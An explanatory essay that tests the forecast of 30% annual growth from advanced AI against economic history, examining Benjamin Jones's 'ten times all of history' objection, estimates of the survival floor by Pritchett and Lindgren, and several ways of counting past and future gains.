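# Is 30% annual growth in world output per person plausible in the light of technological history?

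## The forecast of 30% growth and the objection from history

Economic growth is the rise in the value of the goods and services that people produce. It has been remarkably steady in the richest countries. In the United States, for example, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. World output has grown a little faster, by about 3% a year since 1900, because the population has also grown and some poorer countries have caught up with richer ones. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could raise world growth to 30% a year. The economist Benjamin Jones has objected that 25 years of such growth in output per person would require about ten times all the technological gains of human history. His objection depends on assumptions about what income measures, how little a person can live on and how long the growth lasts.

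### Where the 30% comes from

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could bring about explosive growth by 2100, which he defined as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (the total yearly output of all countries). He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far off transformative AI might be. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product to grow at 20–30% a year, and had estimated the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson set out to check those estimates, which would be too high if economics gave strong grounds to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century. His 30% threshold is a round number, about ten times the present growth rate.

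Davidson offers historical and theoretical reasons to take 30% growth seriously. In the reconstruction of past output he used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold increase would have some precedent. The theory is that for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI systems that can do the work of people would restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on building more of them.

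Calling the result a forecast of 30% growth is a little misleading. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, multiplying a more than 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. He also put the probability that growth slows so much that the world economy doubles only about every 50 years by 2100 at 25% or more.

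In 2001, before the 30% threshold was proposed, the economist Robin Hanson added machine intelligence to a standard growth model and got growth of around 40% a year, according to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The paper defines explosive growth as gross world product exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If the world lost half its output in a disaster and rebuilt it the next year, the 100% growth in the second year would not count, because output would only have returned to its earlier level.

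Five years after Davidson's report, people inside AI companies are giving numbers of this size. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth in the decade ahead could reach "30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100% a year if the doublings are annual.

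In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. (This Jones is Charles I. Jones, a different economist.) They attach no probability to it, and Anthropic's public summary of the work, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that some reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Expectations for the next year or two are much lower, even among enthusiasts. In September 2026 Elon Musk guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026) described even that as far above any mainstream forecast.

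### Total output, output per person and technology

Gross world product is the number of people multiplied by output per person, so growth in either can raise it. Output per person is the value of what the average person produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economists also call it real GDP per capita, where GDP (gross domestic product) is the total for one country. If the population grew by 30% in a year and output per person stayed the same, gross world product would grow by 30%, but the average person would be no richer.

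The human population is growing by less than 1% a year, so 30% growth in total output today would mean about 29% growth in output per person. In the past, when growth mostly took the form of more people, total output could grow without people becoming much richer, and this may happen again if the new workers are machines. Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's report, raised the possibility of a virtual AI economy that grows at 30% a year beside a human economy that does not. Output per human would then rise rapidly, with little connection to how people live.

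Davidson's definition concerns total output, whereas Jones's objection concerns growth in output per person. The claim to test is that output per person, averaged over the world, could grow by 30% a year.

The forecast is also ambiguous about where the growth would happen. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the highest levels of technology and output per person, usually represented by the United States. Countries behind the frontier can grow by adopting existing methods, which economists call catch-up growth. Jones had assumed that the forecast meant 30% growth in the United States or another frontier economy. Davidson replied that the growth need not happen there. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output averages about $10,000 per person. Bringing everyone up to their level would be a hundredfold rise, or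 about 18 years of growth at 30%, with no new kinds of product. Jones called this a very different claim. Most countries are far behind the frontier for reasons such as corruption, weak property rights and conflict, and he saw no argument that AI would remove them.

Technological progress is improvement in knowledge and methods that lets the same people and resources produce more. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists often infer it from what is left over. A common way to write this, and one that Erdil and Besiroglu use, is

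Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is labour and K is capital (machines, buildings, computers). A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Double both labour and capital and output doubles with no change in A. Double the capital alone, so that each worker has twice the equipment, and output rises by about 23%, again with no change in A.

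Output per person can rise without technological progress, by adding machines. In the standard models this cannot go on for long, because each extra machine adds less than the one before when the number of workers stays fixed, so only better technology can sustain growth over the long run. That is a decent reason to treat long-run income growth as a sign of technological progress. But the returns diminish because machines need workers, and the forecasts of explosive growth assume AI that removes the need for workers.

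### What compounding does

If output grows at a constant yearly rate g, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times what it was, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Multiple after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 24 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 16 years | 4.0 |
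| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 13.8 |

(For a doubling at 15%, Anthropic gives 4.5 years, slightly less than yearly compounding implies.)

Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a plain-language companion to the main report, illustrates the last row by speeding up familiar history tenfold. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into factories and homes; at ten times the pace, this would have taken 7 years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after a ten-hour charge. By 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken about 4 years at the faster pace. The tenfold speed-up is an average, so some fields could stand still while others moved even faster. Davidson's rule of thumb is that a decade of explosive growth would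 bring as much progress as the past century. This is roughly right, since ten years of 30% growth multiplies output by about 14, and a hundred years of 3% growth by about 19.

### Jones's argument

Open Philanthropy asked Jones, among other economists, to review the report. He accepted that growth had sped up greatly in the past and praised the report's balance, but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Several of his reasons concern obstacles: new equipment takes time to build, owners and workers who stand to lose will resist, and tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest of the economy. His comparison with history is a separate argument, about the size of the change. Its steps are as follows.

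1. At 30% a year, output per person doubles about every 2.5 years, so after 25 years and ten doublings people are about 1,000 times richer. (Without the rounding, the multiple is nearer 700.)
2. Below some level of income people starve and a population cannot sustain itself. Output per person in the United States is now about 100 times that survival floor.
3. The whole of human history has therefore produced a hundredfold gain, and 25 years of 30% growth would produce a thousandfold one.
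4. So those 25 years would have to contain all the technological and productivity gains of history "not just once but ten times over".

Jones then asks the reader to picture the hundredfold gain, which includes aeroplanes, skyscrapers, open-heart surgery, industrial robots and satellite navigation, and to imagine advances that raise living standards by ten times more than all of it. For transport, he wonders whether that would mean underground railways that cross the United States in a minute.

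Jones draws a conclusion about technology from premises about income, which requires assuming that a rise in income measures the technological progress behind it. Davidson's reply challenged this assumption. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, output per person rose very little while the population grew by orders of magnitude, so a lot of progress went into supporting more people on the same land and barely raised average income. Jones called this a fair point and accepted that the comparison with all of human history may have been overstated.

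The second step depends on knowing the floor, the lowest output per person on which people can survive. If people could survive on half of what Jones supposes, the historical multiple (today's output per person divided by the floor) would be 200 instead of 100, and "ten times over" would become five times. The hundredfold figure is also for the United States. Average world output per person is well below the American level, so the world's historical multiple is smaller, which makes the objection stronger on this way of counting.

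Jones gets "ten times" by dividing 1,000 by 100, but gains from growth multiply rather than add. A second hundredfold gain on top of the first makes people 10,000 times richer than the floor, not 200 times. Counting doublings instead gives a far smaller answer than ten from the same two numbers, and it isn't obvious which method better measures the amount of technological progress.

The last assumption, that the growth lasts 25 years, matters a great deal. The definition of explosive growth requires only a single year above 30%. Jones later called the figure arbitrary and said that the length of the growth really matters. A century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, which he thought practically the same as infinite growth, but he found a limited period "like a decade" more plausible. A decade would make people 14 times richer, well within the hundredfold gain of the past. The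 rate matters as much as the duration. Amodei's 10–15% a year, sustained for 25 years, would make people between 11 and 33 times richer, so even by Jones's own method it would require less than all of history's gains.

There is separate evidence on each of these four assumptions. The hundredfold figure comes first because every version of the comparison uses it.

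## The survival floor and the rise of incomes above it

The hundredfold figure depends on American output per person, which comes from national accounts, and on the survival floor, which nobody recorded. Jones took his floor from the economist Lant Pritchett, who had estimated it in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) to find out whether the gap between rich and poor countries had widened since 1870. Pritchett had nearly complete records for 17 countries, all of them rich today, but very little data for the poorest ones, so he asked how low their incomes could possibly have been in 1870. A country whose people survived must have had at least enough income to keep them alive, and that minimum can substitute for the missing data.

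His answer was $250 per person per year, in 1985 purchasing-power dollars. A purchasing-power dollar, or international dollar, buys the same amount in every country. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) explains that incomes must be adjusted both for inflation within each country and for differences in living costs between countries. The base year, here 1985, is the year whose American prices are used for the comparison. The adjustment for living costs is large in poor countries, where housing, haircuts and other things that are not traded across borders are cheap. Pritchett estimated that a country with $250 per person in purchasing-power dollars would have only about $70 at market exchange rates.

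### How Pritchett arrived at $250

Incomes below $250 hardly ever appear in the records. The lowest five-year averages in the Penn World Tables, a standard set of international income comparisons, were $275 in Ethiopia in 1961–65 and $278 in Uganda in 1978–82. Pritchett found one lower single-year figure, $220 in Uganda in 1981, during a civil war. Estimates for earlier centuries are higher. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated $531 for India and $523 for China in 1820, and guessed about $400 for western Europe in 1400.

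The older figures are weaker evidence than they look. Pritchett suspected that many estimates for the distant past assume, as he did, that people must have had enough to live on. If so, the estimates cannot confirm that assumption. Historians still use this reasoning to correct data. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, found that official Chinese growth rates implied incomes well below subsistence between 1890 and the early 1950s. According to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), the project now uses a series with slower growth after 1952, which raises its estimates of earlier incomes and helps solve the problem.

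Pritchett used poverty lines and food needs as a separate check. The lowest defensible poverty line he could find was $252 of consumption per person per year. For the median person to reach that line, output per person has to be higher, because households don't consume everything a country produces and high incomes raise the mean above the median. He assumed that households consume 75% of output and that mean income is 1.3 times the median, so output per person must be 252 / 0.75 × 1.3, or $437.

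He also compared calorie intake with income in 113 countries in 1960 and fitted this equation:

ln(calories per day) = 6.37 + 0.183 × ln(output per person)

An income of $250 corresponds to about 1,600 calories a day. People need 2,000 to 2,400 to work productively, and even the lower figure assumes a warm climate, a population with many children, and men who weigh only 110 pounds. National averages below 1,600 have nearly always occurred during catastrophes, such as the famines in China in 1961 (1,586 calories) and Ethiopia in 1985 (1,550).

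This is decent evidence that $250 is very low, but it doesn't locate the floor precisely, because in the equation halving income cuts calorie intake by only about 12%. Taken literally, the equation implies that a country needs more than $800 per person to average 2,000 calories, which is more than China ($567) or India ($766) had in 1960.

Evidence on child mortality supports the same conclusion. Demographers estimate that a population can remain stable only if fewer than about 600 of every 1,000 children die before age five. Using historical incomes and death rates from 22 countries, Pritchett predicted 765 deaths per 1,000 for a country with an income of $250 per person in 1870. Such a population would have shrunk, but the usual estimates for the period are that populations grew by 0.25% to 1% a year. In his equation, a 1% rise in income goes with a 0.59% fall in mortality, so predicted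 deaths drop to 600 only at an income of about $380.

Pritchett chose $250 rather than $380 or $437 because he needed a number that income could not have been below, and he resolved every doubt downwards. He said the figure was not meant to be precise or literal. It may also have changed over time. In his equation, child mortality at any given income fell by about 1.3% a year, presumably because medicine and hygiene improved, so people in earlier centuries may have needed a higher income to keep as many children alive.

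### Running modern growth backwards

Even a rough estimate of the survival floor is enough to show that growth was once much slower. American output per person rose from $2,063 in 1870 to $18,054 in 1990, both in 1985 purchasing-power dollars, which is about 1.8% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, it would have been $250 in about 1753, less than $100 in 1700 and less than $3 a year in 1500, which is too little for anyone to live on.

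Pritchett applied this backward extrapolation to poor countries. American income grew at least fourfold between 1870 and 1960, so a country with less than $1,000 per person in 1960 cannot have grown as fast, because it would have had to start below $250. Of the 125 countries with data for 1960, 42 were below $1,000, and he concluded that the gap between rich and poor had widened enormously. The economist Simon Kuznets had earlier used the same logic to argue that the countries that are now rich started so low that their growth must have sped up at some point. Jones extends the argument to all of history and infers that growth in income per person was close to zero for most of it.

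The floor also shows how close to zero average growth must have been before 1870. The American income of 1870 was about eight times the floor. If people in the year 1 had lived at the floor, reaching the 1870 level would have taken average growth of 0.11% a year. Spread over 10,000 years, the same rise comes to 0.02% a year. These are upper limits, and the limits for most other places are lower still, because the United States was already one of the richer countries in 1870. They apply only to the average, so a society could have grown much faster for a century and then lost the gains.

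The rise in American incomes after 1870 is better established than the rise before it. Income per person in 1990 was $18,054, about 72 times Pritchett's floor of $250. That multiple is the product of a roughly eightfold rise up to 1870 and a ninefold rise afterwards. Economists have reconstructed the ninefold rise from statistics, but the eightfold rise depends on Pritchett's choice of floor. With a floor of $380, the earlier rise would be a little over fivefold, and the multiple for 1990 would be about 48.

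### The cost of staying alive

Another way to find the floor is to price what a person needs to survive. Lindgren (2015), in *The elusive quest for the subsistence line*, estimated energy needs by multiplying the energy people use at complete rest, which depends on their height, weight, age and sex, by a factor for physical activity. He then priced the cheapest realistic diet that supplies this energy and added an amount for needs other than food.

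Lindgren's baseline of 2,100 calories per person per day comes from the "barebones basket", which the economic historian Robert Allen designed for comparing living standards across centuries. The basket consists mostly of oats or another cheap grain, with some beans, a few grams of meat and fat, and small amounts of fuel, cloth, soap, light and housing. Lindgren used a simplified version and got a physical minimum of $0.67 per person per day in 2005 purchasing-power dollars. He converted Pritchett's floor of $250 a year in 1985 dollars to 2005 dollars and got about $405 a year, or $1.11 a day, so his own minimum is about 40% lower.

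He then varied the conditions. Food prices made the most difference, moving the minimum between 50% and 150% of the baseline. Differences in average height moved it between 84% and 115%, and differences in the age of the population between 97% and 110%. He assumed that climate made less than 5% difference. The minimum is $0.27 a day when every condition is at its most favourable and $1.28 when every condition is at its least favourable. Food prices matter so much because a purchasing-power dollar reflects the cost of everything a country produces, while survival depends mainly on the cost of its cheapest grain.

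Lindgren also tried harsher assumptions about what people can endure. A diet of only the cheapest staple lowers the baseline by 35%. If people can also work less and survive severe undernourishment, the minimum drops to $0.32.

No real population could be expected to live on the physical minimum. This minimum is calculated as if food went to people exactly according to need, they bought only the cheapest nutrients, wages always arrived on time, and children never needed medicine. Disease and below-average harvests raise the cost of survival further. Poor people also don't spend their money only on the cheapest nutrients. Lindgren cites household surveys by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo in which people below the international poverty line spent 22–44% of their budgets on things other than food, occasionally including televisions, although many showed clear signs of going hungry. He thinks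 the lowest income a real population could sustain is likely to be significantly higher than the physical minimum, but that too little is known to say by how much.

Lindgren's $0.67 a day is consumption, whereas Pritchett's $1.11 is output, and this difference matters for the historical multiple. Pritchett's adjustments for his poverty line can also be applied to Lindgren's number. Dividing $0.67 by 0.75, because people consume only part of what a country produces, and multiplying by 1.3, because income is unequal, gives $1.16 a day, almost the same as Pritchett's floor. The adjustments are crude, but they suggest that the two estimates hardly conflict. An average person needs about $0.67 a day, and a country has to produce something like $1.11 per person a day before its typical inhabitant gets that much.

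Surveys do find people living on less. In World Bank data, a quarter of a billion people consumed less than half a dollar a day in 1984. Lindgren notes that surveys routinely undercount food, and that some of these people were in temporary hardship or were starving. The economist Martin Ravallion, who tried to correct survey data for such problems, estimated in 2014 that the lowest lasting level of consumption in the world was $0.67 a day, the same as Lindgren's baseline. That figure describes the poorest people within countries, so the average for a whole country has to be higher.

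A dispute about China shows how much local details matter. World Bank figures implied that Chinese output per person in 1950 was $326 a year, or $0.89 a day, in 2005 dollars. Maddison and Harry Wu called this well below subsistence. Yuri Dikhanov and Eric Swanson of the World Bank replied that several modern countries had recorded less. Lindgren's estimates allow for incomes far below $0.89 a day in some places, but he sided with Maddison and Wu. After accounting for heights, ages and inequality in China at the time, he calculated that an average of $0.89 a day would not have met the basic needs of most of the population.

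### How far incomes are above the floor today

Jones's ratio of "about 100" is correct only if both numbers are in the same prices. American output per person was $75,492 in 2024, measured in 2021 dollars, according to World Bank figures in Trading Economics' *United States GDP per capita PPP*. Pritchett's $250 is in 1985 dollars. Dividing the first figure by the second would give about 300, which is far too high because prices more than doubled between 1985 and 2021.

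The usual tool for the conversion is the GDP deflator, a price index for everything a country produces. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* (2026), the American index is 110.186 for 2021 and 125.428 for 2024. American output per person in 2024 dollars is therefore 75,492 × 125.428 / 110.186, or about $85,900. Prices in 2024 were about 2.5 times those of 1985, so Pritchett's floor is roughly $620 a year in 2024 dollars. American output per person is then about 139 times the floor.

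Another method skips the price conversion and multiplies the 1990 figure of 72 by real growth since then. In the World Bank series, American output per person in 2024 was 1.73 times its lowest value since 1990, so it had grown by at most that factor since 1990, which gives a multiple of no more than 125. The two methods disagree because the Penn World Tables that Pritchett used put American output in 1990 more than 10% lower than the World Bank series does, after adjusting for inflation.

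Disagreements of this size are normal when a comparison depends on a choice of prices, and they can be far larger over long periods. In *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (2018), Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues give the example of Switzerland, whose output per person in 1872 was 67% of the American level based on income comparisons made close to that time, but over 150% if one works backwards from a modern comparison using national growth rates.

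Jones's round figure of 100 is therefore a little low, but it is the right order of magnitude. Using 125 or 139 instead would change his "ten times over" to seven or eight times.

The world average is much lower. Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita*, which uses International Monetary Fund data, gives 24,795 international dollars for 2024, or 40 times a floor of $620. The Maddison Project's figures, which are in 2011 dollars, give a similar multiple. HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* quotes a world average of $14,574 for 2016 from the project's 2018 release, which is about 32 times Pritchett's floor of about $450 in 2011 dollars. Growth since 2016 explains some of the difference between the two multiples.

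Using Lindgren's estimates of the floor changes all of these numbers in proportion. The table starts with multiples of Pritchett's floor, calculated in 1985 dollars for the American figure for 1990 and in 2024 dollars for the others. It then rescales each multiple by the ratio between Pritchett's and Lindgren's floors in 2005 dollars.

| Floor per day (2005 dollars) | United States, 1990 | United States, 2024 | World, 2024 |
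| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.11 (Pritchett) | 72 | 139 | 40 |
| $0.67 (Lindgren, baseline) | 120 | 231 | 67 |
| $0.27 (Lindgren, most favourable conditions) | 297 | 573 | 165 |
| $1.28 (Lindgren, least favourable conditions) | 63 | 121 | 35 |

The first row suits Jones's purpose best. The others divide a country's whole output by the minimum a person needs to consume to survive, which exaggerates how far incomes could have risen. The $0.27 row is the least realistic because it requires the cheapest food, the shortest people and the most favourable ages all in one place. Lindgren calls this the "rock bottom line" and considers it of little use for judging actual incomes.

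### Why the multiple is an upper limit

The historical multiple equals the growth in income only if people began at the floor. Most past societies with estimates lived above it, partly because poverty can stop population growth long before people run out of food. People who are poor but not starving may have fewer children or move away, and more of them die of infections that spread in crowded, dirty conditions. Lindgren therefore expects that the income at which population growth stops is probably higher than the other minimums he considers.

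Today's incomes are a smaller multiple of a realistic past income than of the survival floor. If people began at $400 in 1985 dollars, Maddison's guess for western Europe in 1400, average American income today is 87 times the starting level rather than 139, and the world average is 25 times rather than 40. If they began at about $525, roughly his estimate for India and China in 1820, the world's multiple is 19. Some places were far above the floor long before modern growth began. Maddison estimates that income per person in the Netherlands was $1,515 in 1700, about six times the floor.

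So measured income per person has probably risen by less than the factors of 40 for the world and 139 for the United States, which makes 25 years of growth at 30% even larger by comparison. Price indexes that miss improvements in quality would have the opposite effect, since they understate how much better off people have become. Lindgren adds that anyone who corrects past incomes for quality has to convert the survival floor with the same corrected index. The past floor would then be much lower in today's dollars, leaving room for far more growth above it.

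## Three ways to compare 25 years of growth with all of history

Output per person is about 100 times the minimum needed for survival in the United States and about 40 times in the world as a whole. Jones compares this past rise with 25 years of growth at 30% a year and concludes that those 25 years would bring ten times the gains of all past history. The same growth can also equal one and a half times or 700 times those gains, depending on how one counts gains in income.

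Growing by 30% a year for 25 years multiplies income by 1.3^25, or about 706. Jones got 1,000 because he rounded the doubling time down from 2.64 years to 2.5, which gives ten doublings in 25 years instead of about nine and a half. A thousandfold rise would take 26.3 years. The rounding barely affects his argument, though correcting it lowers the factor of ten in his comparison to about seven.

### Three counts of the same growth

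If income at the survival floor is 1, American income has risen from 1 to 100 over the whole of history. A further 25 years of 30% annual growth would raise it to about 70,600.

Jones divides the multiple for the future rise (706) by the multiple for the past rise (100), so he would get about 7.

Comparing absolute gains gives a much larger number. Output per person has risen by 99 over all of history, from 1 to 100, and would rise by about 70,500 over the next 25 years, roughly 700 times as much.

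Counting doublings gives a much smaller figure. The hundredfold rise over all of history is 6.6 doublings, and the 706-fold rise from 25 years of 30% growth would be 9.5, or 1.4 times as many.

| Histories in 25 years of 30% growth | United States (multiple of 100) | World (multiple of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing the multiples | 7 (Jones's ten, with his rounding) | 18 |
| Comparing absolute gains | about 700 | about 700 |
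| Counting doublings | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Only the ten is Jones's own figure. The others are new calculations from his premises and from the world multiple.

The counts also differ in how much they depend on the survival floor, the least certain number in the comparison. For the United States, halving the floor lowers the count by division from 7 histories to 3.5, but the count by doublings only from 1.4 to 1.2. The count by absolute gains would barely change, because nearly all of today's income is above the floor either way. Maddison's estimates of past incomes imply world multiples of 19 to 25, which give 28 to 37 histories by division and 2.0 to 2.2 by doublings.

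### What division measures

Unlike the other two methods, division gives results that don't add up. Income rises about 27-fold in each half of the 25 years, so by division each half equals 0.27 of a history, but the whole period equals seven. Even 25 years with no growth would equal a hundredth of a history, because a growth factor of 1 divided by 100 is 0.01.

Repeating history's gains ten times would literally mean ten successive hundredfold rises, which would make people 100^10, or 10^20, times richer. Nobody proposes this, and even at 30% a year it would take about 176 years, since each hundredfold rise takes 17.6 years.

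Division compares the sizes of two gaps. Americans 25 years from now would be 706 times richer than Americans today, who are 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation. The future gap is seven times the past one. This comparison is a fair way to convey how strange such a world would be, and Jones used it partly for this purpose, but it doesn't measure how many advances would be needed to get there.

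Absolute gains matter for questions about physical scale. If people went on buying the same kinds of goods, an economy producing 706 times as much would need roughly 706 times the materials and energy, and would have to add nearly all of that capacity within 25 years. But absolute gains are a misleading measure of how unusual the growth is, because every doubling adds about as much income as all of earlier history. Income doubles every 35 years at the ordinary American growth rate of 2% a year.

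### Which steps are equal

Jones's conclusion is about technology, so the best count is the one whose steps represent equal amounts of technological progress. Under most growth models, that means counting doublings, which treats a rise from 1 to 2 and a rise from 50 to 100 as equal steps, as growth rates do. Davidson says explicitly that in the models he finds most plausible, each new "idea" raises incomes by a fixed percentage. On that definition, 25 years of 30% growth would require 1.4 times as many ideas as all of history has produced. It would require more than 1.4 times the research effort, because the same models assume that each idea takes more research than the one before.

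Robin Hanson also measured history in doublings, but he used total world output, which grows with population as well as with output per person. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) he estimated that output doubled nine times while people lived by hunting, seven and a half times under farming and a little over nine times since industry began, or about 26 times in two million years. With a constant population, 25 years at 30% would add nine and a half doublings, about as many as the industrial era up to 2004 and a little over a third of the total. The early figures are rough, but they show that the answer depends heavily on whether population growth counts as progress.

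There is also evidence against treating equal percentages as equal steps. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the usual assumption that total factor productivity grows by a steady percentage, so that its yearly steps get larger as its level rises. The alternative is that it grows by steps of constant size. (Callum Jones is not the Jones who criticized Davidson.)

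They fitted both models to American data for 1947–1983 and used them to predict productivity up to 2019. The model with steady percentage growth gave predictions that were far too high, while the model with constant steps came close. If productivity in 1947 is 1, it has risen by about 0.025 each year. It had doubled after 40 years, so the same step then amounted to growth of about 1.25%, down from 2.5%. In a longer test on data from 1890 to 2022, they initially gave the constant-step model a weight of only 10%. Its weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then rose to almost 100%.

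If constant steps are the right unit of progress, the comparison should be between absolute gains in productivity rather than income. Income rises faster than productivity because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines. Philippon (2022), who first set out the idea of constant steps in *Additive Growth*, estimated productivity before 1890 by raising income per person to the power of two-thirds. By the same conversion, the hundredfold rise in income over all of history reflects a 22-fold rise in productivity, and the 706-fold rise from 25 years of 30% growth reflects a 79-fold one. The absolute gain in productivity over those 25 years would then be about 80 times the gain over all of history. At the present step size, a gain that large would take around 10,000 years.

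However, Philippon found that the steps got larger in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and he linked the last increase to electrification. The American step after 1933 was a little over three times the earlier one. For a 79-fold rise in 25 years, the average step would have to be about 400 times its present size.

This is the best available argument for a count much larger than 1.4, but it is not decisive evidence about all of history.

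The two models make similar predictions when growth is slow, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from before 1914. Growth in constant steps can look much like percentage growth over several centuries if the steps occasionally jump in size. Converting income to productivity also assumes that machines need workers. If AI removes that need, income could rise a lot with much less progress in productivity.

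A list of inventions is no better as a unit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the progress of the past century by listing discoveries and inventions, including quantum theory, penicillin, the atomic bomb, oral contraceptives, high-yield crops and the internet, along with political and philosophical ideas such as decolonisation and existentialism. These items have no common measure, so the list cannot be multiplied by ten or by 1.4. Jones's aeroplanes, skyscrapers and satellites have the same problem. They illustrate the size of the past gains, but the number ten comes entirely from income.

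### How long the growth lasts

Jones later called his 25 years arbitrary and thought that a decade was more plausible. The choice of period matters more than any uncertainty about the survival floor. The table uses the American multiple of 100, except in the last column.

| Years at 30% | Income multiplied by | Histories, by division | Histories, by absolute gains | Histories, by doublings | World histories, by doublings |
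| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.04 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.14 | 13 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 706 | 7 | about 700 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 248 billion | 2.5 billion | 250 billion | 5.7 | 7.1 |

By Jones's own method, a decade of 30% growth equals about a seventh of all the growth in history. Measured in doublings, it equals more than half. His method therefore makes short periods look easier, and long ones look harder, than counting doublings does. Counting doublings can also mislead, because a modest number of them can describe a physically impossible world. A century of 30% growth contains fewer than six times as many doublings as all of history.

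Twenty-five years of growth at Amodei's 10–15% a year would produce between half and three-quarters as many doublings as the rise in American output per person from the survival floor to today.

### A century of progress in a decade

Davidson instead offered Jones his rule of thumb that a decade of explosive growth would bring as much progress as the past century did. This comparison doesn't depend on the survival floor, and it uses a century with fairly good records.

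For total output, a decade of 30% annual growth equals about 89 years of 3% growth. The figure is less than 100 years because growth compounds, so a growth rate ten times as high makes output double only about nine times as fast.

But the 3% is Davidson's figure for total output, and output per person at the frontier has grown by only about 2% a year. Charles Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts American growth per person at 2.06% a year for 1900–1950 and 2.16% for 1950–2007. A century at 2% makes people about 7 times richer, and 30% growth would do that in seven and a half years. Ten years at 30% would match about 132 years at 2%.

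So Davidson's comparison is slightly too strong for total output and too weak for output per person, which is what he and Jones were discussing. The difference is too small to justify "ten times over", but it does mean that a decade of 30% growth in output per person would be a bigger change than Americans experienced over the twentieth century.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people would have experienced the compressed century. If everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

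### Starting from the level instead of the rate

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend working in the opposite direction, by first asking how much richer people will be by a given date and then calculating the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years, which sounds like a lot, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%, and if that rate continued for another 15 years, people would be 100 times as rich. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is near, expect most people to arrive at lower growth rates this way than by guessing the rate directly.

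Within Jones's 25 years, repeating the hundredfold American rise would take growth of about 20% a year, and repeating the fortyfold world rise would take about 16%. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would amount to considerably more than one repetition of either rise. Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate immediately. If it starts slowly, it has to be even faster later to reach the same level by the same date.

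Judging by the level can also mislead, because even ordinary growth leads to results that sound implausible. In *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that another century of world growth at 3.5% would make the economy about 30 times bigger. Morris thinks the resources now in use could not support an economy that size, so even continuing a familiar trend would require profound changes in what people produce and how. At 30% a year, the economy would reach the same size in 13 years.

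## Reconstructions of world output and past accelerations

Davidson's historical case for 30% growth is that the world economy's growth rate has already risen tenfold more than once. Hardly anyone recorded output before 1800, so the claim depends on figures economists have built from population estimates and assumptions about living standards.

### How economists estimate early output

Davidson used a series from his colleague David Roodman's 2020 paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Roodman started with an estimated 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and multiplied by $400 per person per year, Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gave a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 purchasing-power dollars. The $400 is an assumption, like the survival floor.

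For later dates, Roodman relied on Maddison's estimates of output per person, but up to 1500 he had them only for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. He filled the gaps by assuming that output per person rose and fell with population. His estimates therefore fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

The population figures before 1500 come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes them insisting that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other historians' totals rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because these writers mostly copied or adjusted one another's figures.

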